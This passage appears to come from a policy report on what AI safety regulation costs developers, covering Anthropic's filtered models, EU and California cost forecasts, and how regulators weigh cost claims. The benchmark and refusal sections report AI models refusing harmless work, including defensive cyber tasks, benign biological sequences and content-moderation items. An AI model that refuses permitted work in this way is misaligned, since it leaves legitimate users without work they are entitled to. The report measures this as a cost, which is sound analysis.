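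Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The identical prices don't show that the filter costs customers nothing, because Anthropic decides who may use Mythos. If anyone could buy either version, a higher price for Mythos would show what customers would pay to avoid the filter.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, compares the two directly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of 66 technical tasks done by typing commands, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. Each score has a standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about two standard errors of the difference. If the safeguards had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in 20.

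Whether Fable 5.1's score of 55.8 is a loss depends on the baseline. It is 5.1 points below the same model's score with looser safeguards, but 3.5 points above Claude Opus 5's score of 52.3. A customer moving from Opus 5 gets a better product, though not as good as the one Anthropic could have sold. Under HSE's baseline, none of the 5.1-point loss would count as a cost of a rule requiring the filters Fable 5.1 already has.

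For cybersecurity work the loss is much larger. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers fire so consistently on its cyber tests that the model performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8, so it publishes no separate cyber scores for Fable. A security team without access to Mythos therefore loses nearly all of Mythos's improvement over Opus 4.8. The classifiers are meant to keep that improvement from criminals, so the gap in cyber scores reflects both the loss to legitimate users and the benefit of restricting criminals, and doesn't show how much of each.

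Blocked defensive work is a clearer cost. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many each product's filter would block. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said it aimed to reduce false alarms but, as with the weapons filter, gave no figure to check. By September, its own measurements showed that false alarms had fallen.

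Part of the improvement came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets users look for weaknesses in source code, which is mostly defensive work, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often need it. This resembles an agency softening a rule between proposing and issuing it. A better filter also contributed, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

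The system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic ran those evaluations without the extra safeguards it applies to the public product, so the result reflects the model's training but not the filters. A developer could truthfully quote this low rate to a regulator even if its filters blocked customers' harmless requests every day.

Switching models can also reduce safety. In an audit of Fable 5.1 with all its filters on, Anthropic found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because the older model that takes over is less well aligned. HSE's rule about safety measures that introduce new risks would still require a developer to count this effect.

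### What "with fallback" means in a benchmark score

When another model answers the flagged questions, the published score combines the results of both models. Suppose a filter flags 10 of a test's 100 tasks and sends them to an older model. If the new model can do 80 per cent of any group of tasks and the older model 60 per cent, the published score would be 78 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the new model alone.

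| How the tester counts flagged tasks | Score | Apparent cost of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80% | – |
| Older model answers them (with fallback) | 78% | 2 points |
| Each one is a failure | 72% | 8 points |
| Leave them out | 80% | None |

All three filtered scores are correct, but they measure different things. The score with fallback reflects what customers get in Anthropic's own apps, where the switch is automatic. Customers who connect their software directly to the model get a refusal unless they have turned on the fallback, so the score that counts refusals as failures may be closer to their experience.

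*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from independent testers whose scores for Fable 5 were affected by its safety filters. Vals AI, a testing company, published two scores for each test, one with fallback and one counting refusals as failures. On its overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.14 per cent with fallback and 74.92 per cent with refusals as failures. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the scores were 93.18 and 55.56 per cent, and Fable 5's rank fell from second to 94th. Vals AI found that the filters refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. The filters can therefore affect "less than 5 per cent of sessions", as Anthropic says, and still make the model nearly useless to biologists.

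Another company, Artificial Analysis, recorded a fallback to the older model on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its index and included that model's answers in Fable's score. Fable still came first, but the combined score does not show the safeguards' effect. Anthropic now discloses for some results that a score includes another model's answers. Its score for Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, a test of professional health questions, includes answers from Opus 5 wherever the filter blocked Fable.

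On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on the tasks that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0 per cent overall. If Fable would have done as well on the diverted tasks as on those it handled alone, the filter lowered the overall pass rate by 0.8 points. The article also says that Fable refused about 35 per cent of the tasks, but the three pass rates imply that the filter diverted only about 15 per cent, so the larger figure probably measures something else.

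Testers also complained that Anthropic's programming tool showed the switch to the older model only in a separate log entry, so they had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days to help it detect misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to hand over its private questions. For a bank or hospital with confidential data, a similar condition could be a bigger drawback than any refusal, and benchmark scores would not include that drawback.

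### Refusals that outsiders counted

Two other papers from 2026 count refusals on a specific job instead of a general test. *BioFirewall* tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless.

| Model | Toxins it refused to assess | Harmless sequences it refused to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

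Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8 did. It also refused slightly more toxins, but the margins of error overlap, so it may have given no extra protection. If Opus 4.8 can refuse about as many toxins while refusing 6.6 per cent of harmless sequences, most of Sonnet 5's refusals of harmless sequences look unnecessary, and HSE would not let a developer count them as a cost. The comparison covers one narrow task, though, and the two models may have been stricter about different things on other tasks.

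Haiku 4.5 refused nothing, and a developer could advertise that as a model without over-refusal, but it offered no protection by refusal either.

*GMP* (2026) describes a content moderation test in which a model decides whether posts break a platform's rules. GPT-oss 20B, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, refused more than 90 per cent of the items, usually by returning nothing. The researchers attribute this to its safety training, although an empty answer could also be a technical fault. Moderators have to show a model unpleasant material, so one that refuses this often is of almost no use to them.

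The researchers then left such models out of their main analysis. This is a sensible way to compare moderators, but it excludes the models with the highest safety cost, so an estimate of the cost of safeguards based on the remaining models would be too low. The surveys of past rules have a similar gap because they omit any rule that an agency dropped because it looked too expensive.

### The cost of waiting

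Safeguards can delay a model's release, a cost Leike called a time-to-deployment tax. The Mythos models provide one rough measurement of it. Anthropic gave the first of them, Mythos Preview, to a limited group in April 2026 and said it hoped to offer models of that ability to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Ordinary customers waited about two months, until Fable 5 came out in June.

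Delaying a new model costs its developer less than the revenue the model would have earned in that time, because customers keep spending on the old one. Suppose the new model would bring in £10 million a week and the customers waiting for it spend £7 million a week on the old one. An eight-week delay then costs £24 million instead of £80 million. The loss could be larger if some customers switch to rivals rather than wait.

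Anthropic may also have had too little computing capacity to meet demand. When it launched Fable 5, it expected very high demand and planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks unless capacity allowed it to stay. A company in that position can't serve many more customers by releasing a model earlier, because its chips are already busy. Its loss from a delay is the extra profit per chip that the new model would have earned, which only the company can calculate.

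Anthropic later suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apologised to customers for the disruption, and then restored the models. Whatever the reason, a suspension is useful evidence about the cost of losing customers, which doesn't appear on an invoice. The company can see how many customers switched to Opus 4.8, how many stopped using Claude and how many came back. A regulator could ask for those records to check a prediction of lost customers.

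OpenAI's decisions in 2026 leave less to compare. The company paused some training and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the substitute. A pause delays every model that depends on the training, but it costs little if other work, such as testing, would have held up the release anyway. Shelving Astra costs OpenAI whatever that model would have earned beyond what Sol earns. Sol's sales will eventually appear in OpenAI's accounts, but Astra's would remain a forecast unless the company released it, and even then a later launch would face different rivals.

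## Forecasts of what AI laws will cost developers

The European Union's AI Act led to an unusually detailed public dispute about its cost. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, placing the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as systems that assess students. Three months later, Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to a pro-industry American think tank. The researchers who had estimated the cost for the Commission replied that he had misused their figures, which start from the same cost per system but add up to about €2.4 billion for the same years.

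### The cost of one system

That cost comes from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone carried out in late 2020. They took €170,000 as the cost of developing a typical AI system and called this amount one unit. They listed the tasks each requirement would create, took the hours for each task mostly from standard German government tables, and priced the work at €32 an hour.

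| Requirement | Yearly cost per unit |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 (17% of €170,000) |

This total may be too low because it assumes an hourly wage of €32. Most of the experts at one of the project's workshops said that this did not reflect what AI specialists earn. The researchers kept the figure because it was the EU average for the information and communication sector and the critics worked in richer economies. Staff time makes up about 80 per cent of the total, so doubling the wage would raise the total to about €53,000, or 31 per cent of the cost of development.

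The figure for human oversight is even less certain. The researchers assumed it would take a tenth of a data scientist's time, plus some software and training, but said they did not know what kind of oversight the law would require. If a person had to check every benefit claim a system rejected, one full-time reviewer at the same wage would cost €62,400 a year, more than twice the estimate for all five requirements.

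The researchers also assumed that the cost of compliance rises in proportion to the price of the system. A model that cost €170 million to develop would count as 1,000 units and cost €29 million a year to keep compliant. That estimate is probably too high for a large developer, which writes only one set of documents for the model. For a firm with a €17,000 system, the estimate is probably too low, since some paperwork costs the same whatever the system's size.

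### From one system to €31 billion

To get a total for the whole economy, the researchers divided forecast AI spending in the EU by €170,000 and multiplied the result by €29,277. Their higher market forecast for 2025 was €66.3 billion, which gives about 390,000 units and a cost of €11.4 billion for the year. The costs for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, almost exactly Mueller's total.

In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that this calculation ignores the fact that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study had assumed to be 10 per cent of the total. CEPS also objected that it ignores the required work firms would do without the law, such as checking that a system is accurate. The table shows how the five-year total changes with each assumption, using the study's yearly figures and its higher market forecast.

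| Share of AI systems covered | Who used or suggested the share | If firms would do nothing anyway | After subtracting what firms would do anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Commission, low end | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |
| 10% | CEPS and partners | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 15% | Commission, high end | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion |
| 35% | Mueller, in his defence | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
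| 100% | Mueller, in his total | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |

The dispute is almost entirely about how much AI the rules cover, which accounts for a factor of ten in the estimates, while existing practice accounts for a factor of only 1.3. When the Commission complained, Mueller told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that sectors making up as much as 35 per cent of the European economy were exposed to the high-risk rules. Even if he was right, his own method would give €11 billion, about a third of the figure he had published.

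The 35 per cent is also hard to defend, because the Act lists particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, a system that assesses students is high-risk, but one that plans school bus routes is not. Mueller had a better argument when he called the Commission's 10 per cent arbitrary. CEPS and its partners admitted that nobody knew the real share, and he pointed out that regulators could add to the list later. If they do, the forecast will be too low, as early expectations for Superfund were.

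Mueller's forecast also counts some costs twice. He predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent, but a firm that abandons a system pays nothing to make it comply. If investment had been a fifth lower throughout the forecast period, his €31 billion estimate would have been about €25 billion.

### What firms would do anyway

The smaller correction, for existing practice, is based on a guess. CEPS and its partners assumed that the IT industry, which they considered the best prepared, already did half of what the Act would require. They scored the other sectors by how heavily each used data. Transport scored about a ninth as high as IT, so they expected existing practice to save it 5.6 per cent of the cost.

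They then assumed that the other sectors would catch up with IT by 2025, and faster from 2023, because they expected the law to be enacted in 2022. This treats some compliance as something firms would have done anyway, since a firm that improves its records because a law is coming is already complying with it. Without this catching up, the saving stays at about 9 per cent a year instead of reaching 36 per cent, and the total at 10 per cent coverage is about €2.9 billion instead of €2.4 billion. The mistake is small compared with the disagreement over coverage, and firms may also have become cheaper to regulate as they learned.

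A Commission official told Tech Monitor that companies have to make their systems accurate and robust anyway to sell them. Mueller answered that if so, the law was unnecessary. He was partly right, because work that firms would do anyway should be subtracted from the law's benefit as well as its cost, as with the pollution cuts that EPA overlooked. But by the study's figures, firms would do most of the work only because of the law, and any benefit would come from that work.

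### Costs missing from the totals

High-risk systems also need certification, which brings the study's own total for 2021 to 2025 to about €4.4 billion. The researchers estimated that certification would cost €23,000 for a system that needs a new assessment and €16,800 for one inside a product that inspectors already check. They assumed an outside body would examine every high-risk system. The Act as adopted lets many developers assess their own systems, so this part of the forecast may be too high.

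The €4.4 billion does not include quality management systems, the internal procedures that providers of high-risk AI must have. A company with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and have a single product assessed, then €71,400 a year. The two sides also disagreed about these figures, and both made mistakes.

In the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller said that a business with a turnover of €10 million would face costs of up to €400,000. He seems to have added the first year's maintenance to the top of the range, which gives the maximum for a company of 100 people. The study's first-year estimate for a company of 50 people was €216,000 to €319,000.

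The official told Tech Monitor that most companies already had a quality system and so would pay nothing extra. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff had called counting this cost "misleading". But the Commission's own contractors estimated that a 100-person company with an existing system would still pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and get one product assessed. Haataja and Bryson, who criticised the Commission's analysis and also commented on Mueller's, looked at costs to individual organisations, which depend heavily on the quality system but not on the share of all AI systems that the law covers.

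CEPS and its partners also left out the cost of waiting for certification before selling a product, which they called a major opportunity cost. In a fast-moving market, the wait could cost a developer more than the paperwork.

The companies contributed little to these estimates in public. When the Commission consulted on its plans in 2020, it received 408 position papers. Up to 84 per cent of them, and up to 74 per cent of those from businesses, did not explicitly mention costs. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, warned of a "significant bottleneck" but gave no figure in the passage that the study quotes. American car makers also said little about the cost of most proposed rules.

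### What the EU forecasts can be tested against

Both forecasts covered 2021 to 2025, but the high-risk duties did not apply in any of those years. Lawmakers finished the Act later than expected and have since postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Both forecasts were therefore too high for those years, but this is not evidence about the cost per system. Some firms will have spent money preparing, and delay may also make compliance cheaper, as it seems to have done for CFCs.

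Once the duties start, comparing forecast and actual total compliance costs will be misleading unless the comparison adjusts for the size of the market. The study's lower forecast of European AI spending in 2025 was €31.7 billion, and its higher forecast was more than double that. Both came from market research that predates ChatGPT. A later total of €6 billion could mean that compliance cost more than expected or that Europeans bought more AI than expected.

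The forecasts also omit the duties that matter most to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and they began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models, and those with the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Companies' spending on these duties therefore can't show whether either forecast was right.

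Any measurement of the cost of those duties must also account for what developers were already doing, because several tested their models for dangerous abilities before the law required it.

### California's rules on automated decisions

Unlike the EU so far, California has official cost estimates from both before and after it narrowed its rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency drafted rules for businesses that use software to make important decisions about people, such as those on jobs or loans. The same package required cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. In August 2024, the agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) put the first-year cost at $3.5 billion for about 52,000 businesses.

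| Part of the 2024 package | First-year cost | Yearly cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | – |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |

Less than a quarter of the $3.5 billion first-year cost concerned automated decisions, so quoting the full figure as the cost of regulating AI overstates it about fourfold. The later costs are also less informative than they look, because in every row they are 15 to 30 per cent of the first-year figure, which suggests that the agency applied one assumption to all three. CEPS and its partners instead applied the same 17 per cent every year.

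CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*, a campaign page by the state's chamber of commerce, claimed "$14 billion in business costs" and more than 100,000 lost jobs over ten years, and cited the agency as the source of both figures. The $14 billion seems to be the $3.5 billion plus ten years at the agency's average of $1.0 billion. But the California Department of Finance (2024), which reviewed the assessment, describes the $1 billion as the average over the first ten years, so the total is about $10 billion. Even adding up the top of every range in the table gives only $11.8 billion.

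The claim about jobs is a selective quotation. The agency's model projected that employment would fall by up to 126,000 in 2030 but would be 241,000 higher by 2036, the end of the ten-year forecast. Neither estimate is very reliable. The Department of Finance broadly accepted the agency's method but asked it to explain why statewide investment would rise by nearly 36 per cent, including in sectors the rules did not directly affect.

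In May 2025 the agency published a revised draft that cut back the rules on automated decisions and removed the regulation of AI, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, complained that the agency had narrowed the rules to reduce costs for business. That August, the agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gave a new total of $4.8 billion over ten years, about half the original. Most of the gap between this total and CalChamber's $14 billion comes from the change in the rules, so the comparison doesn't show that business exaggerated threefold.

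The revised figures also have problems. The statement lists a less strict alternative that would cost $7.8 billion, more than the rules the agency adopted. The agency probably didn't recalculate the alternatives. The benefit listed for the other alternative, $186 billion, is exactly ten years of the $18.6 billion annual benefit that the 2024 assessment gave for the original draft.

The statement also raises the estimated benefit of the adopted rules to $282 billion, although they had become narrower. Its ten-year period starts a year later, and nearly all the benefit comes from preventing cybercrime. The agency expected cybercrime to grow very fast, so the annual benefit rises from $1.0 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, or by almost 70 per cent a year. The rules would easily pass the gross disproportion test on these figures, but mostly because of that growth rate.

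The agency finalised the rules in September 2025. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) gives January 2026 as the start of the new obligations. The forecast will be awkward to check because it contains two different predictions. The total works out at about $92,000 per business over ten years, while the statement's figures for a "typical" business add up to at least $210,000. Many businesses may have only some of the duties, which would explain the difference. But if an auditor later finds an average of $150,000, the first prediction will have been too low and the second too high.

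### State laws on advanced models

Predicted and actual costs are even harder to compare for laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for the most expensive models, and companies and trade groups campaigned against it. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, so there is no actual cost to compare with predictions.

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, the following year. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Because SB 1047 would have required more, the cost of complying with SB 53 cannot show whether the claims about SB 1047 were right. New York's RAISE Act, another law on advanced models, does not take effect until January 2027.

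SB 53 defines the models it covers partly by the computing power used to train them. A forecast of the law's cost that counts only the models above that threshold today will probably be too low, because developers keep training larger ones. This quantity error would probably make the forecast of the law's benefit too low as well.

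## How a regulator should weigh a developer's cost claim

Nobody can yet compare the predicted and actual costs of the main AI laws, so a regulator has to judge a developer's claim on the evidence it can get before deciding. That evidence will often be inconclusive, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. British and American workplace law place that burden on opposite sides.

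### Who has to prove the cost

When a British prosecutor charges an employer with failing to do everything reasonably practicable, *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974) requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable "to do more than was in fact done". The employer has to show this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

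In 1975 an MP asked the government to move the burden of proof under the Health and Safety at Work Act to the prosecution. Harold Walker, a minister at the Department of Employment, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable because the Act required them to (Hansard, *health and safety breaches proof*). In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002) the Court of Appeal upheld section 40, which puts the burden on the defendant, against a challenge based on the presumption of innocence, partly because the defendant is the one who knows what it could have done.

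An AI developer that has seriously considered a biology screen should have a cost estimate on file, with the assumptions behind it. If it writes its first estimate after the regulator proposes a rule, the regulator has some reason to trust the estimate less.

Section 40 covers only prosecutions for breaking duties of this kind, so it doesn't help a regulator that wants to write a specific rule, such as one requiring every chatbot to have a biology screen.

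The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible, on the basis of the best available evidence". When an industry challenges a standard in court, OSHA has to show that it had substantial evidence that the standard was feasible.

The lead industry challenged OSHA's lead standard as infeasible, and a federal appeals court decided the case in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980). The court said that OSHA needed "a reasonable estimate of compliance costs" and had to show that these costs probably wouldn't "threaten the existence or competitive structure of an industry". A standard could be feasible even if it would probably put a few marginal firms out of business. OSHA could also count on technology that firms had not yet adopted. Once OSHA had shown that a typical firm could comply, any firm that wanted relief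 had to prove that it would have difficulty complying.

The court upheld the lead standard for industries including smelters and battery makers, and sent it back to OSHA for those where the agency had too little evidence. OSHA's estimate of the unit cost still turned out too low, because a court can require a reasoned forecast even if it cannot tell whether the forecast will be accurate.

In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), manufacturers argued that OSHA had to weigh the cost of its cotton dust standard against the benefit. The Supreme Court disagreed. It read "feasible" as "capable of being done," so OSHA needed cost figures only to show that the industry could survive the standard.

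OSHA had two cost estimates, one from its own contractor and a lower one sponsored by the industry, and it chose the industry's. The manufacturers objected that their figure was for a somewhat weaker limit, and OSHA replied that the same study overstated costs in other ways. The Supreme Court accepted the appeal court's finding that OSHA had "considered criticisms of each, and selected suitable estimates of compliance costs". OSHA made its choice by examining the assumptions in each study. If it had assumed that industry always exaggerates, it would have chosen the wrong one.

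The two countries' tests also give firms different incentives to exaggerate. A developer that earns billions could survive the cost of a £150 million screen or a £300 million one, so it gains little under the American test by doubling its claim. The British test compares cost with benefit, so the same doubling can change the outcome.

### Which costs British regulators count

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces the "reasonably practicable" duty at nuclear sites. Its guide *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, updated in October 2025, tells inspectors to ask what more the duty holder could do to reduce the risk, and why it shouldn't do it. The duty holder has to answer the second question with evidence. It may count lost profit as a cost, but inspectors should check that its costs are "fairly represented and not over-inflated".

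HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* is more detailed. HSE says its main interest in a duty holder's costs is to make sure all the appropriate ones are included and "to challenge where costs appear extraneous or excessive". Neither regulator wrote its guidance for AI, but most of the rules can be applied to it, as the table shows for a developer that adds a biology screen.

| Rule | Effect on the developer's claim |
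|---|---|
| The cost must relate only to the safety measure | If engineers rebuild the chatbot's software to add the screen and also make it faster, the developer counts only the work on the screen |
| Production that is only postponed costs little more than the interest on it | A customer who signs a contract a month late is a small loss, and one who goes to a rival is a large one |
| Only the extra part of a shutdown counts (ONR's example is a power station outage) | If other tests would have delayed the release anyway, the developer counts only the additional delay |
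| The duty holder should try to fit the work into planned downtime | A developer that could add the screen to its next scheduled model can't claim the cost of withdrawing the present one |

Under figures HSE set in 2003, duty holders should discount future costs by at least 3.5 per cent a year and future health benefits by no more than 1.5 per cent. At those rates, a cost of £1 million in ten years' time counts as about £709,000 today, and a health benefit of £1 million counts as about £862,000. This favours a screen if most of its costs and benefits lie years ahead.

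HSE and ONR both say that a cost-benefit analysis can't make the case on its own. ONR treats the comparison of costs and benefits as primarily qualitative and uses the figures to support it. When a duty holder says a measure costs too much, HSE usually requires a sensitivity analysis, which changes the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion still holds. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. HSE is not persuaded by a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor, unless the duty holder has already used the extreme value.

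A regulator can have good guidance and still know little about costs. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* lists "improving ONR's knowledge of the costs imposed by regulatory decisions" as a possible improvement. A new AI regulator would probably know less than ONR, which supervises a small number of licensed sites with long histories.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator estimates that a biology screen would prevent harm worth £20 million a year. It treats the risk as serious and applies a disproportion factor of ten, about the highest HSE expects. The developer must then adopt the screen unless it would cost more than £200 million a year. The developer claims it would cost £300 million a year.

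The regulator doesn't know the true cost, but it can work out how likely the cost is to exceed the limit. A convenient assumption is that the cost is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The true cost is then as likely to be more than double the middle estimate, the median, as it is to be less than half of it. It can't fall below zero, and it has a long upper tail, which fits Simpson's argument that regulatory costs are lopsided. The formula is

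P(cost > L) = F( (ln *m* − ln L) / σ )

where L is the limit, *m* is the median estimate of the true cost, σ is the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, and F(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The example uses a σ of 0.8, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the true cost is within a factor of 2.2 of the median. That value is an assumption, but the errors Simpson found in agencies' estimates were at times much larger.

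If the regulator takes the claim at face value, *m* is £300 million. The difference between the natural logarithms of 300 and 200 is 0.405, and dividing it by 0.8 gives 0.51. About 69 per cent of a standard bell curve lies below 0.51, so the screen has a 69 per cent chance of costing more than the limit. If such claims are typically double the actual cost, *m* is £150 million, and the chance falls to 36 per cent.

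Now suppose somebody runs a trial of the screen that puts the median cost at £100 million, with a σ of 0.5. To combine it with the claim, the regulator weights each logarithm by 1/σ², so the more precise source counts for more:

ln M = (ln *m*₁/σ₁² + ln *m*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

s = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The claim has a weight of 1.56 and the trial has a weight of 4. If the regulator halves the claimed cost, the combined median M is £112 million and the combined standard deviation s is 0.42, so the chance that the screen's cost exceeds the limit is about 9 per cent.

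| Evidence | Median cost | Average cost | Chance that the cost exceeds £200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim at face value | £300 million | £413 million | 69% |
| Claim halved | £150 million | £207 million | 36% |
| Claim at face value, plus the trial | £136 million | £149 million | 18% |
| Claim halved, plus the trial | £112 million | £123 million | 9% |

Without a trial, the outcome depends on how much the regulator discounts the claim. The chance falls below half once the discount is more than a third, so the developer would be exempt after a discount of a quarter but not after a discount of a half. With a trial, the developer has to adopt the screen whether or not the regulator discounts its claim.

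In the second row, the cost is probably below the limit, but rare expensive outcomes raise the average to £207 million, slightly above it. A court applying the balance of probabilities would find against the developer, while a regulator comparing the average cost with the limit would exempt it. The regulator should therefore choose its measure before it sees the claim.

The calculation also assumes that the trial's errors are unrelated to the claim's. If the developer ran the trial and, for instance, wrongly blamed the screen for every customer who left, the trial and the claim would agree because they shared a mistake.

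The disproportion factor can matter more than any of this. With a factor of three, the limit would be £60 million. Even with the claim halved and the trial included, the chance that the screen costs more than that would be 93 per cent.

The benefit is also uncertain. In HSE's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure hundreds, and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Preventing it over the plant's 25 years is worth only £9,283, so at a factor of ten the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. If the chance were one in 10,000, the company might have to spend ten times as much. Engineers can estimate how often a chemical process explodes, but nobody has comparable records of chatbots helping to make biological weapons, so the £20 million may well be the least reliable figure in the earlier example.

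A regulator could use HSE's approach to uncertainty to decide the first row of the table without judging the developer's honesty. The claimed cost is 15 times the benefit, which is 50% above the factor of ten. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, HSE would not consider that margin a convincing reason to leave the screen out.

### The case for and against a fixed discount

A regulator could instead announce that it will halve every cost claim from a developer. The argument for this is that, in the few studies that tested industry's own forecasts, they were usually too high, and by more than the agencies' forecasts were. Simpson says that industry generally has "a powerful incentive to overstate costs". Accepting every claim at face value amounts to a discount of zero, which the record suggests is too low.

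A fixed discount is also easy to apply. A new regulator with few economists could use it from the start, and developers would know in advance how the regulator would treat their figures.

One objection is that nobody knows how large the discount should be. Car makers' forecast of the cost of replacing CFCs was between about 1.6 and 30 times too high, while their estimate for the extra brake light was about right. Halving is a rough choice, and the result in the worked example depends on whether the discount is more or less than a third.

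Simpson also warns that it would be premature to revise agencies' cost estimates downwards. This doesn't directly apply to a developer's claim, but it matters when the regulator has already corrected the developer's figures to make its own estimate, because a further discount would correct the same exaggeration twice. HSE's gross disproportion test creates a similar risk, since HSE says the test's bias towards safety already makes up for some of the imprecision in the figures.

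Developers would also respond to a known discount. Suppose a screen really costs £150 million and the regulator always halves claims. A developer that claims £300 million has to adopt the screen, so next time it claims £500 million and avoids it. An honest developer whose screen costs £300 million would report that figure, see it cut to £150 million, and have to adopt a screen that costs more than the limit, so it does worse than the dishonest one. Under a scheme like Kwerel's, firms do best by telling the truth, but his depends on a market in pollution licences, and a rule about screens has nothing equivalent.

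Discounting only the cost is also the wrong way to correct a quantity error, because the error inflates the estimated benefit too. If the screen would prevent only £10 million of harm, the limit falls to £100 million, and a screen with a median cost of £150 million again has a 69 per cent chance of exceeding it.

Some estimates are too low because they leave out costs. Harrington and colleagues describe work by Fraas and Lutter, who found that for three of the five EPA hazardous waste rules they examined, the agency had not counted the cost of handling items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps. EPA had been unsure whether the rules would cover these items, and they did. It later exempted them, at an estimated saving of $200 million. A cost estimate for an AI rule could have the same gap if, for example, the rule turned out to cover every small company that adapts a large developer's model.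 *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) groups the reasons researchers have given for wrong estimates into six kinds. Only one, the failure to foresee new technology, mainly leads to overestimates. Another, costs that the agency never counted, mainly leads to underestimates, and the other four can lead to either.

Regulators can also ask for too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that British nuclear regulators often make "overly conservative and costly decisions" out of proportion to the risk. A regulator that already does this would make the problem worse by halving every cost claim. But the taskforce also blamed the industry, much of which is close to a monopoly and has little financial reason to challenge expensive demands. AI developers compete, so an AI regulator is more likely to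 hear too many objections than too few.

The nuclear reforms show how long it can take to change such rules. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

The objections are stronger than the case for a fixed discount, mainly because the record supports suspicion of industry's claims but not any particular discount. A regulator can instead treat an unsupported claim as less reliable, which in the formula means raising σ and leaving the median alone. If the regulator keeps the developer's £300 million but gives it a σ of 1.5, and then adds the trial, the combined median is £112 million and the chance of exceeding the limit is 11 per cent. This is almost the same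 result as halving the claim, and the regulator doesn't have to guess the size of the exaggeration.

A larger σ also reduces what the developer gains by exaggerating. Doubling the claim raises the combined median by about 21 per cent with a σ of 0.8, but by only 7 per cent with a σ of 1.5. However, the method needs a trial or other independent evidence. With the developer's claim alone, a σ of 1.5 still leaves a 61 per cent chance that the screen costs too much.

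### Ways to check a claim

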